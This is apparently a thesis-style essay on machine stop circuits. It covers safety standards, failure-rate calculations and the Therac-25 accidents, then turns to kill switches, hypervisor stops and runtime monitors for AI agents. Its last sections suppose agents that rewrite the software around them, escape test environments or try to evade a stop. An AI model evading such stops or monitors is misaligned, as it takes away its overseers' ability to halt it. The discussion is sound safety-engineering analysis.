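| K1 and K2, Category 3 | 90% | 4.29 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| K1 and K2, Category 4 | 99% | 2.47 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

The value for K1 alone is the reciprocal of 100 years in hours. IDEC, a maker of safety relays, lists the same values as the others in its product data for devices with the same Category, coverage and MTTFD. In Category 4 the designer may use the full 169 years, which lowers the PFH to roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and leaves the grade at PL e.

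A channel with an MTTFD of 100 years fails dangerously 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. If 2% of these failures have a common cause that disables both contactors, they occur 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is about half of the Category 3 figure and more than 90% of the Category 4 figure. In Category 4, the feedback loop finds nearly all single failures, so almost all of the remaining failure rate comes from common causes. The figure for this best-graded version of the circuit therefore depends mostly on the assumed 2%, which comes from a checklist.

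These figures cover only the contactors, so the designer has to add the PFH of the other parts of the stop path. IDEC gives 4.62 × 10⁻⁹ for one of its Category 4 relay modules, which would bring the total to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. Designers may be able to exclude a failure to open for the button's direct opening contacts if they justify it, but in some cases this exclusion is valid only for lower PLs.

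These values also apply only under certain conditions. IDEC rates some of its products in Category 4 with 99% coverage for currents up to 3.6 amperes, but only in Category 3 with 90% coverage for currents up to 5 amperes. The tables also assume 20 years of use at a constant failure rate, which a worn contactor no longer has. In its 2024 amendment to IEC 62061, IEC added a formula that divides B10 by the operations per year to give the time until 10% of such parts have failed. With B10D instead of B10, the formula gives about 17 years for K1 and K2, so the operating company has to replace them before the 20 years are over, even if they still work.

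### Architectures A to D in IEC 62061

IEC 62061 starts from the structure of each subsystem, such as the pair of contactors, and has four basic architectures. They differ in the number of channels and in whether the subsystem has diagnostics:

| Architecture | Channels | Diagnostics | Hardware fault tolerance | Closest Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | No | 0 | B or 1 |
| B | Two | No | 1 | None |
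| C | One | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| D | Two | Yes | 1 | 3 or 4 |

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults that a subsystem can withstand and still work. One fault can disable the stop if the tolerance is 0, but it takes two if the tolerance is 1. The reference circuit has architecture D. Without the feedback loop, its contactors would have architecture B, which has no close counterpart in ISO 13849-1 because Category 3 requires fault detection wherever it is reasonably practicable.

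The designer calculates the PFH of each subsystem and adds them up. However low the total, the standard also limits the SIL that the designer can claim for each subsystem. These limits, which IEC calls architectural constraints, depend on the subsystem's hardware fault tolerance and its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or detected. For example, if the safe failure fraction is at least 60% but under 90%, the designer can normally claim at most SIL 1 for a single channel and SIL 2 for two channels.

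The safe failure fraction can make a design look safer than it is, because harmless failures raise the score. The 2024 amendment to IEC 62061 includes an approximation that leaves them out. This approximation divides the rate of detected dangerous failures by the rate of all dangerous failures, giving the diagnostic coverage.

### How beta limits the benefit of a second channel

Architecture B is the simplest case for seeing what the second channel is worth. The usual simplified formula is:

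PFH = (1 − β)² × λ₁ × λ₂ × T + β × (λ₁ + λ₂) / 2

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the dangerous failure rates of the two channels, T is the period of use without a full test, and β is the beta factor.

The first term covers two separate failures. Without diagnostics, a failed channel goes unnoticed for the rest of the period. At a random moment, the chance that a particular channel has already failed is about λT/2, and the other channel then fails at the rate λ. Since either channel can fail first, doubling the product gives λ²T for identical channels. The factor (1 − β)² removes shared failures, which the second term covers. Shared failures need no earlier failure, so their rate is not multiplied by the small chance that one channel has already failed.

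For two channels that each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 20 years or 175,200 hours, the results are:

| Beta factor | Two separate failures | One shared cause | Total per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 57 times |
| 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 27 times |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 times |
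| 100% | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | None |

Even with a common cause factor (β) of 2%, shared causes account for more than half of the total. At 100%, the second channel adds no protection because everything that disables the first channel also disables the second.

Hauke and colleagues write that a beta factor of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. That seems too strong for this example, where two channels are still nine times better than one. The loss is more obvious near the limit of a grade. If the channels have an MTTFD of 100 years, a beta factor of 10% alone contributes 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is too many for PL e however good the diagnostics are.

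Halving the failure rate of both channels cuts the first term to a quarter but the second only to a half. More frequent testing reduces only the first term. A designer with two well-monitored channels therefore gains most by looking for causes of failure that both share, such as a common power supply or cabinet.

IEC 61508, the general standard, has a similar formula for safety functions that are needed less than once a year. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the version for two channels, in which the rate of separate failures is again squared and the rate of shared failures is not. The formula has one beta factor for failures that the diagnostics miss and another for those they find. It gives the probability that the function fails when needed, so the result is not directly comparable with a PFH.

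In 2026, ISO published further formulas for machines in the technical report ISO/TR 13849-3. They use Markov models and cover single-channel and two-channel circuits, with and without diagnostics. ISO notes that different methods can give different PFH values for the same circuit because each makes its own simplifications. The second digit of a PFH value therefore means little. Beta affects PFH much more than the choice of method does.

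### Architecture or probability

ISO 13849 grew out of EN 954-1, which relied on architecture. An assessor could trace each possible fault through the circuit diagram and see whether the machine still stopped. The first edition of IEC 62061, in 2005, followed IEC 61508 in relying on calculated probabilities of failure. Each approach goes wrong in cases that the other handles well.

A circuit in a higher Category can be more likely to fail dangerously than one in a lower Category if its parts are less reliable. Two channels with an MTTFD of only 3 years each and low diagnostic coverage still meet the structural requirements of Category 3, but their PFH is around 10⁻⁵ per hour, about ten times that of the single good contactor in Category 1.

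A requirement based only on probability can accept a design that a single fault defeats. Without the cap of 100 years, K1 on its own would have an MTTFD of 169 years and a PFH of 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the range for PL d. The press would then be acceptable even though one welded contact could make it impossible to stop. The calculation also relies on rough estimates. When manufacturers provide no figures, designers use general databases that usually do not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, and they assume that half are dangerous. A structural rule gives some protection against errors in these estimates.

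ISO 13849-1 kept the Categories of EN 954-1, the standard it replaced, and added failure rates, diagnostic coverage and the common cause score. Hauke and colleagues call this a balancing act. Machine builders apparently wanted this combination. In a 2012–2013 survey by ISO and IEC, 90% of the 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1, far more than used IEC 62061.

ISO and IEC also tried to merge the two standards. In 2010 they jointly published *Guidance on the application of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061*. According to Hauke and colleagues, IEC proposed a single standard in 2011, and work on it began in 2012 as ISO/IEC 17305. The experts argued heatedly, the project fell at least two years behind schedule, and the ISO committee abandoned it in October 2015.

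The standards have nevertheless grown closer. IEC 62061 originally covered only electrical and electronic systems, but IEC extended it to other technologies in 2021. ISO 13849-1:2023 has a subclause on how PL and SIL correspond. Both now require a suitable structure as well as a low enough failure rate, and a designer cannot freely trade one for the other.

ISO 13849-1 still reflects some of the old disagreement. Since 2015, it has let designers determine a PL without an MTTFD for mechanical, hydraulic and pneumatic output parts that have no reliability data. The designer uses well-tried or proven components and reads an estimated PFH from the Category. This is close to the EN 954-1 approach, with that estimate added. The new Markov formulas instead give designers a more detailed calculation.

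### What the numbers leave out

A PFH covers random hardware failures. Hauke and colleagues call it a theoretical value that describes the quality of a design but does not allow conclusions about how often accidents will happen. Specifying the wrong safety function, for example by leaving out one of the press's two doors, does not worsen the calculated PFH.

To limit systematic failures like this, the standards require designers to write down what the safety function must do, check each stage of the design against the previous one, control changes and test the finished system. Designers must also build in protection against the mistakes that remain, such as monitoring whether a program runs its steps in the right order. They either meet these requirements for the PL or do not, and the process does not produce a failure rate.

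The requirements are particularly important for software, whose failures are all systematic. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of code in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. Someone other than its writer should therefore review the software specification. IEC 62061 applies independence to people as well as channels, with an annex on the minimum levels of independence for those who review, test and validate a design.

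Common cause failure falls partly under each of the two approaches. A programming error shared by two identical channels is a systematic failure, but it is also one of the causes that beta is meant to cover. The checklist covers such an error only indirectly, through the 20 points for diversity, and a design can pass without them. A beta factor of 2% is not derived from counts of software errors, and software experiments provide evidence on whether it is realistic for programs. Different controllers can also fail together from a cause outside their programs. In one example from Hauke and colleagues, an overvoltage in the power supply disables two ordinary programmable controllers of different designs at once.

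The calculation also leaves out deliberate interference, for which IEC refers designers to a separate specification, IEC TS 63074, and to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. A failure rate could not represent such interference anyway, because it describes events that happen at random, regardless of whether anyone needs the stop at that moment, and a person who wants to keep the press running can choose when to interfere. ISO 13849-1 also lets designers ignore two simultaneous faults with different causes, because this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. But someone with a key to the control cabinet and two pieces of wire could bridge K1 and K2 within a minute, without changing any value of λ or β in the calculation for the press.

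## The case for a stop that bypasses the controller's software

All software failures are systematic, so a low hardware failure rate is little evidence that a stop will work if it depends on a program. One response is to keep complex software out of the stop path. Its supporters point out that an engineer can check a simple circuit fault by fault, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a large program may fail.

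### Why a simple circuit is easier to check

A contactor can weld shut, fail to close or lose a spring, and a wire can break or touch another wire. A stop circuit with ten parts that can each fail in three ways has 30 possible single faults and 405 possible pairs of faults in different parts. An engineer can work out what the machine does in each case. The fault table for the reference circuit covers six of them.

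Testing every possible combination of values is impossible for most programs. Two 32-bit numbers in a controller's memory have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and a computer that tested a million of them per second would need about 585,000 years. Testers try a sample because the program behaves the same way for most combinations. But a fault may appear only at one value, or only if two events happen within the same fraction of a second.

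Long trouble-free operation is also weaker evidence than it seems. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the limit for PL e, testers would need about 30 million hours without such a failure. That is 3,400 years on one machine, or one year on 3,400 machines. The conditions would have to match real use, and hours run before a change to the program would no longer count in full.

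The check of the circuit is complete only for the types of fault on the engineer's list, and it can't show that the circuit does the right thing. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, note that most computer-related accidents have come from wrong or missing requirements, not coding errors. A circuit's requirements can also be wrong, but "cut the power when someone presses the button" leaves less room for mistakes than the specification of a whole controller.

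### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as high as electron treatment, because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved either the magnets that spread the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays into the beam. In a third position, a mirror let the operator align the patient with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the high current came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

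AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines that could run without one. Both models kept the hardware interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is in a safe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing routines from both earlier models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justification.

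Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, and Leveson and Turner document six overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient later died of cancer | Unknown |
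| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Patient died after five months | Missed correction |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's simulation | Patient died after three weeks | Missed correction |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Patient died in April | Counter overflow |

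In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss corrections entered during most of that time. The operator typed quickly and finished within the eight seconds, so one routine left the beam set for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and, because the overdose had saturated the detectors, a dose far below the prescription. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again.

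AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the malfunction depended on typing speed. Leveson and Turner report that AECL could reproduce it only after Hager explained how fast to type.

The fault behind the 1987 accident was in a counter that the software also used to decide whether to check the turntable's position. It made the check only when the counter was not zero. A set-up routine added one to the counter on each pass, and it ran several hundred times before a treatment. The counter had one byte of memory, so it could not go above 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the mirror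 position.

AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant hours of use. Even with no dangerous failures, 2,700 hours would show only that such failures occur less often than about once every 900 hours, at the same 95% confidence.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

Whenever a new class of students began learning to operate the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. After the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that certain ways of editing the treatment data triggered these shutdowns, and that both machines had the same software fault. But the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning and kept the beam from turning on.

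Few accidents come this close to a natural experiment. The same programming error blew fuses on one machine and killed two patients on the other. The protective circuits on the first machine worked before anyone knew the fault existed, which is the main advantage supporters claim for simple stops.

The 1987 accident at Yakima gives some further support. After Tyler, AECL planned several changes, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, independently of the software. It had not yet installed them at Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented the accident, even though a different fault caused it. But the changes also included new software, so the manager's statement doesn't show that the circuit alone would have been enough.

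The comparison is limited because it concerns one fault, the machines differed in more than their interlocks, and the software errors behind three of the six overdoses remain unknown. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause and also point to poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check of the turntable position in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not install it at the time, and four more overdoses followed. When the Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant.

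The interlocks on the Therac-20 also hid the fault. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since the centre acquired it, but nobody connected this with a dangerous software error until people had died elsewhere. An interlock that trips repeatedly is evidence of a problem that someone has to investigate.

The comparison also doesn't show whether simplicity or independence made the difference. A second computer with its own sensors might also have kept the beam off. Leveson and Turner write that designers can build protection against software errors into the software itself. They object to a design in which one software error is enough to cause a catastrophe.

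The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless came to rely on hardware. In February 1987, one of its directors wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The final correction plan, in July, included the independent shutdown circuit and an interlock to keep the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who found no errors in the functions that controlled scanning and beam energy, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore gave both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Edward Miller of the FDA later wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the dangerous software problems were gone, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

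### The separation rule in IEC 61511

In refineries and chemical plants, the ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts down the process if it becomes dangerous. Clause 11.2.4 of the current edition of IEC 61511-1, *Functional safety* (2016), requires the safety system to be "separate and independent" from the control system to the extent that the safety system's integrity is not compromised.

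The rule applies if the company does not intend to qualify the control system itself to IEC 61511. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long worked on the US committee for the standard, sees virtually no reason to qualify it. With a qualified control system, operators would need formal approval and paperwork every time they changed a set point, which he thinks generally makes a plant impossible to run.

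The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists five reasons for separating the safety system from the control system. Separation reduces common-cause failures, leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it against unauthorised access, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound. The points about validation and analysis are similar to the argument for simple circuits, since an assessor who can leave out the control system has much less to check.

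The standard also lets a company claim that the control system reduces a risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless engineers design and manage that system to IEC 61511. A SIL 3 shutdown function must reduce risk by a factor of more than 1,000. A backup controller that takes over when the first one fails does not count as independent, because the two share parts such as firmware and diagnostics.

Clause 11.2.8 requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that acts on the valves or other final devices without going through the safety system's own logic. According to a second-hand story in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), this requirement originated with a malfunctioning toilet. If the story is true, it is an example of a cause that few engineers would have listed.

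The rule has exceptions. The two systems may exchange operating data. They may also share a sensor or valve if the designer can show that a failure of the control system does not compromise the safety function. The difficult case is a part whose failure both creates the danger and disables the protection. For example, a tank's level sensor may read too low. The controller then opens the inlet valve, and the safety system, which uses the same sensor, does not detect the overfilling. The standard allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. In its guidance to the first edition, IEC (2003) calls this difficult to achieve in practice even at SIL 1. If the systems share a valve, IEC recommends that the safety system cut off the valve's power source directly at the actuator, so that its action overrides the controller's.

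Designers may also depart from the rule on manual stops if the safety specification provides for it. For example, according to the guidance, the emergency stop may go through the safety system's logic if a plant has to shut down in a particular sequence.

In practice, companies separate the logic of the two systems to very different degrees:

| Arrangement | What the control and safety logic share |
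|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The same logic controller, and sometimes the same processor |

In 2017, the 61508 Association said that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent but that there were still few common systems. It considers independence harder to demonstrate for a common system and notes that security risks grow with integration.

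IEC 61511 gives only limited support for simple hardware, because it accepts software in the stop path if that software meets the standard. Most of its requirements for logic concern programmable safety controllers. The standard does exclude the ordinary controller's software, which is larger and changes more often than the safety software.

### The argument applied to AI models

A large AI model is an extreme case of a controller whose failures nobody can list. AECL found the counter fault in the Therac-25 by examining the program, and could correct it with a small change. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and usually no single line of code corresponds to a particular mistake. Its input can be almost any text, including text nobody anticipated. A model acting as an agent with administrator rights may also be able to change the software around it. On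 this view, the stop should depend on something simple that the agent cannot rewrite.

The first edition of IEC 61511-1 allowed designers to use certain programmable controllers for safety functions up to SIL 2 based on experience with them. For SIL 2, it required a formal assessment showing, among other things, that the safety system used neither artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration. This restriction did not apply to the ordinary controller.

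Some researchers now propose simple physical stops for AI. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough if a company controls the servers. He considers this technically trivial to do locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signal from the authorities. This is a form of de-energise to stop, but it is less simple than unplugging a cable because the signal needs electronics and an organisation behind it. Vermeer's point is that AI systems depend on physical equipment that people can switch off. Neither he nor Nitzberg argues in the article that a simple stop is better because engineers can analyse it completely.

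The argument is also incomplete for AI, because it covers the act of stopping but not the decision to stop. The Therac-25's new circuit could compare the strength of a pulse with a fixed limit. No comparable measurement shows that an agent is deleting the wrong files or breaking into another company's network. A person or a monitoring program has to detect this, and the program may be nearly as hard to analyse as the agent. A simple power switch still helps, because it works whatever the reason for using it, but it can't help if the problem goes undetected.

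### Bluntness and cost

Critics object that simple stops are blunt, since cutting the power to a data centre to stop one agent would also interrupt every other customer's work. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute tells Hall that a single switch is too simple for such an interconnected set of technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers a range of measures that can stop or isolate a system, or safely reduce what it does.

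But a simple switch can control a small area. A factory could have one emergency switch for the whole hall and still have separate contactors for each press. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) make a similar point about AI in *AI Kill Switches*. Operators can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and can block one network address or many. They add that broader measures may cause more collateral damage, and that an agent that has escaped its test environment may require several of them at once. A narrow stop also requires the operator to find where the agent is running, which adds back some of the complexity that a simple switch avoids.

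The harder objection is Vermeer's, that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where it would be trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position. The Therac-25 shows how such pressure can weaken a stop. For many malfunctions, the operator could resume treatment with a single key, up to five times in a row. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. After the Hamilton overdose, the Canadian regulator wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment instead of letting the operator continue, but AECL only reduced the retries from five to three.

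Process plants limit unnecessary shutdowns by making the shutdown system one of several layers. The ordinary controller and the operators handle most disturbances, and the shutdown system acts only if they fail. IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify how often each safety function may shut down the plant unnecessarily. Operators of AI systems could likewise try a narrow software stop first and use the power switch only if that fails.

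They could also combine the two with a timer, like the one that removes an electronic drive's torque whether or not the drive has braked. For an agent, software could save the work in progress before a separate timer cut the power. Less work would then be lost, but the stop would not depend on the software. The delay would have to be short, however, because the agent could keep acting until the power went off.

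## The case for software stops with proven separation

Cutting the power is not always safe. A pendulum balanced upright on a motor-driven arm falls over when the motor loses power, and a drone drops out of the air. Something has to keep controlling such a machine until it is safe, and that is usually software. Engineers who defend software stops argue that designers have to show independence with evidence, and that a program can be independent of the control logic just as a circuit can.

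Separate hardware also adds cost and weight. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that running ordinary and safety software on separate computers duplicates hardware, which rarely suits robots or vehicles with tight limits on size and power. Wen and Tan describe an industry trend of moving safety functions onto powerful shared computers. For process plants, The 61508 Association (2023) calls the air gap between control and safety logic a "legacy concept".

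### What separation on a shared computer requires

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, applies the independence rule for shared systems to programs. An annex in IEC (2010) gives non-binding guidance on techniques for keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) describes the evidence assessors should look for. Ordinary software must never compromise the safety software's access to any resource, including memory, processor time, inputs and outputs. The designers must show either that the two are completely independent or that every violation of independence is controlled, and document their reasons.

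| Resource | How ordinary software could disable the stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It overwrites the stop's data | Hardware that blocks access to the stop's memory |
| Processor time | It gets into a loop and never lets the stop run | Fixed time slots or a reserved processor core |
| Inputs and outputs | It blocks the port that the stop uses | Exclusive assignment of the port to the stop |
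| Communication | Its message reaches the stop late, corrupted or mistaken for a safety message | Sequence numbers, checksums, time limits and sender identities |

Memory is the easiest of these to protect, because most larger processors have a memory management unit that checks each access against a table of permitted addresses. Processor time is harder to protect. Even if the stop has its own core, the cores usually share caches and the connection to main memory, so a demanding program on one core can slow down another. According to *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021), isolation has to limit this interference in the worst case, not just on average.

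Many designs enforce the separation with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides the computer into virtual machines. A static partitioning hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own cores, memory and devices at start-up and does not reassign them later. In measurements from *Jiao* (2026), a robot's control loop meant to repeat 1,000 times a second kept much closer to its schedule with this isolation.

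The standard requires an analysis of non-interference, but Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked on a mailing list for safety engineers how anyone establishes "that it is done well" (Ladkin, 2013, *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*). Mathematical proof is one possible answer, since it can cover all the values that testers could never try. IEC has since published a specification on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software, which Britain adopted as BSI's *PD IEC TS 61508-3-2:2024* (2024). A proof still depends on a correct specification and on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

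Failure-free operation is also stronger evidence if engineers already have good reason to trust a program. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, without other information, *n* hours with no failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same run makes it likely that the next 10*n* hours will also be free of failures. On that basis, 10,000 hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of use, or about a year of continuous operation for 11 machines. The calculation assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so a software update or a new security threat can invalidate it.

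### Two processors on one chip

Wen and Tan's emergency stop, a prototype for self-driving vehicles in confined areas, shows how much of this evidence a small project can produce. Channel A runs on one of the chip's built-in processors, and Channel B runs on a processor that the designers built from the chip's programmable logic. Each channel independently determines whether to stop.

Every 5 milliseconds, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message with its status, a sequence number, a changing pattern and a checksum. If the channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, or valid messages stop arriving for that long, the channel that detects the problem enters an error state and stays there until someone presses reset. Each channel also keeps two copies of its critical data in separate memories, compares them every millisecond, and regularly checks that its program has not changed. If a program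 hangs for 50 milliseconds, a watchdog restarts it. Channel B's watchdog is itself software on the same processor, so a fault that stops the processor from handling interrupts could disable both channel B's program and its watchdog.

Wen and Tan calculate a diagnostic coverage of 96% for channel A and 93% for channel B. Most of the inputs to this calculation are typical values from ISO 13849-1, not measurements:

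| Part of the stop path | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 99% | 99% |
| Logic | 90% | 80% |
| Output | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 96% | 93% |

The output figure is hard to accept because the prototype's outputs only light indicator lamps. The prototype has no final switch to stop a vehicle and no check that an output has changed. If the output figure were 0%, the averages would fall to 63% and just under 60%, far below the 90% the design needs for medium coverage.

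In the fault tests, Wen and Tan unplugged each of channel B's two inputs in turn, then used software commands to make the channel report itself faulty. Channel A detected all four faults and entered its error state, and the results were equivalent with the roles reversed. In another test, they altered a program checksum, and the channel detected the mismatch. But many of the software commands set the flag that a diagnostic would set after finding a fault, so they tested the reaction to a detected fault and not the detection. Wen and Tan injected no physical faults into the chip. They also report no test with ordinary vehicle software running alongside the stop, so the results don't show whether such software could delay it.

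The calculation puts the stop at Category 3 and PL d. Wen and Tan note that the same values could reach PL e on the standard's chart, but they claim only PL d because the output stage is missing.

The two channels still share the chip and its power supply. Both programs also follow the same four-state plan for when to run and when to stop, so if the plan is wrong, both channels will make the same mistake and comparing them will not reveal it. Wen and Tan acknowledge that their cross-checks miss any fault that affects both channels identically. They give the design 80 points for measures against common cause failure, where the pass mark is 65. However, 25 of these points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they did not test on the prototype. Without those points the design scores 55 and fails, though a finished product might earn them.

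### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The thesis concerns a stop that a person triggers with a button. Runtime assurance goes further by using software to determine when to take control away from a complex program. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that keeps the machine safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switching.

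Nesti and colleagues built one for an upright pendulum, using the same family of chip as the thesis used. A neural network balanced the pendulum from a virtual machine running Linux. The simple controller and the monitor ran in another virtual machine. Only that machine could read the sensors and drive the motor, so the network could only send it suggestions.

The monitor uses the pendulum's state *x*, which consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change, to calculate an instability index:

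s = xᵀPx

The matrix P defines an ellipsoid around the upright position. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that the simple controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state inside the ellipsoid, where *s* is below 1. If *s* reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It returns control to the network only when *s* drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also switches if the network's suggestions stop arriving on time.

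When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the simple controller in time to recover it. The timings show why a simple monitor is easier to trust. Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples, while a full cycle through Linux and the network took 289 to 3,976 microseconds, against a limit of 4,000.

Nesti and colleagues point out a gap in the guarantee. One bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state before allowing each command. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also checked the ellipsoid by sampling points on its boundary, which provides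 good evidence but not a proof.

In principle, engineers can retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating the safety argument, because the argument concerns only the monitor and the fallback. This is a large advantage for AI, where new versions appear every few months. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a common way of certifying such monitors violates the conditions for reusing the safety argument.

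### Guards for systems that contain AI

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to AI. They think it is infeasible to understand a trained model well enough to rule out dangerous faults, so they prefer to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards". How well this works depends on what information the guard needs.

An AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. Neither system needs AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way. A conventional program can calculate whether a manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrian's position, which usually takes AI to determine.

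Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same classifications would probably have done no better.

One remedy is to use several layers of protection, as process plants do. Nuclear power stations add a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the shutdown system. It intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, so the shutdown system has to act less often. In a car, a second AI system could monitor the first, with simple emergency braking behind both. Designers can also change the task, since a driverless shuttle bus on its own track needs a much simpler protection system than one in traffic.

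Later work has mostly kept this structure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes limiting what a learned controller may do instead of trying to verify the controller completely. *GURU* puts a rules engine between AI agents and validated algorithms for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

The guarantees become weaker when the AI produces plans or advice in words. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks an AI agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests AI advice for industrial plants, borrows the separation used in runtime assurance but does not claim its formal guarantees.

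### Software stops for AI agents

The hypervisor is a natural place to put a stop for an AI agent. Nesti and colleagues note that their hypervisor can monitor a virtual machine from outside, shut it down and restore a trusted backup. Malicious software inside the virtual machine cannot tamper with this monitoring as long as the isolation holds. The cluster manager, which starts and stops programs across many servers, can end one agent's processes and leave everyone else's running, whereas cutting the power to a server usually stops other users' processes too.

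Companies already sell such stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The switch also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test of this claim.

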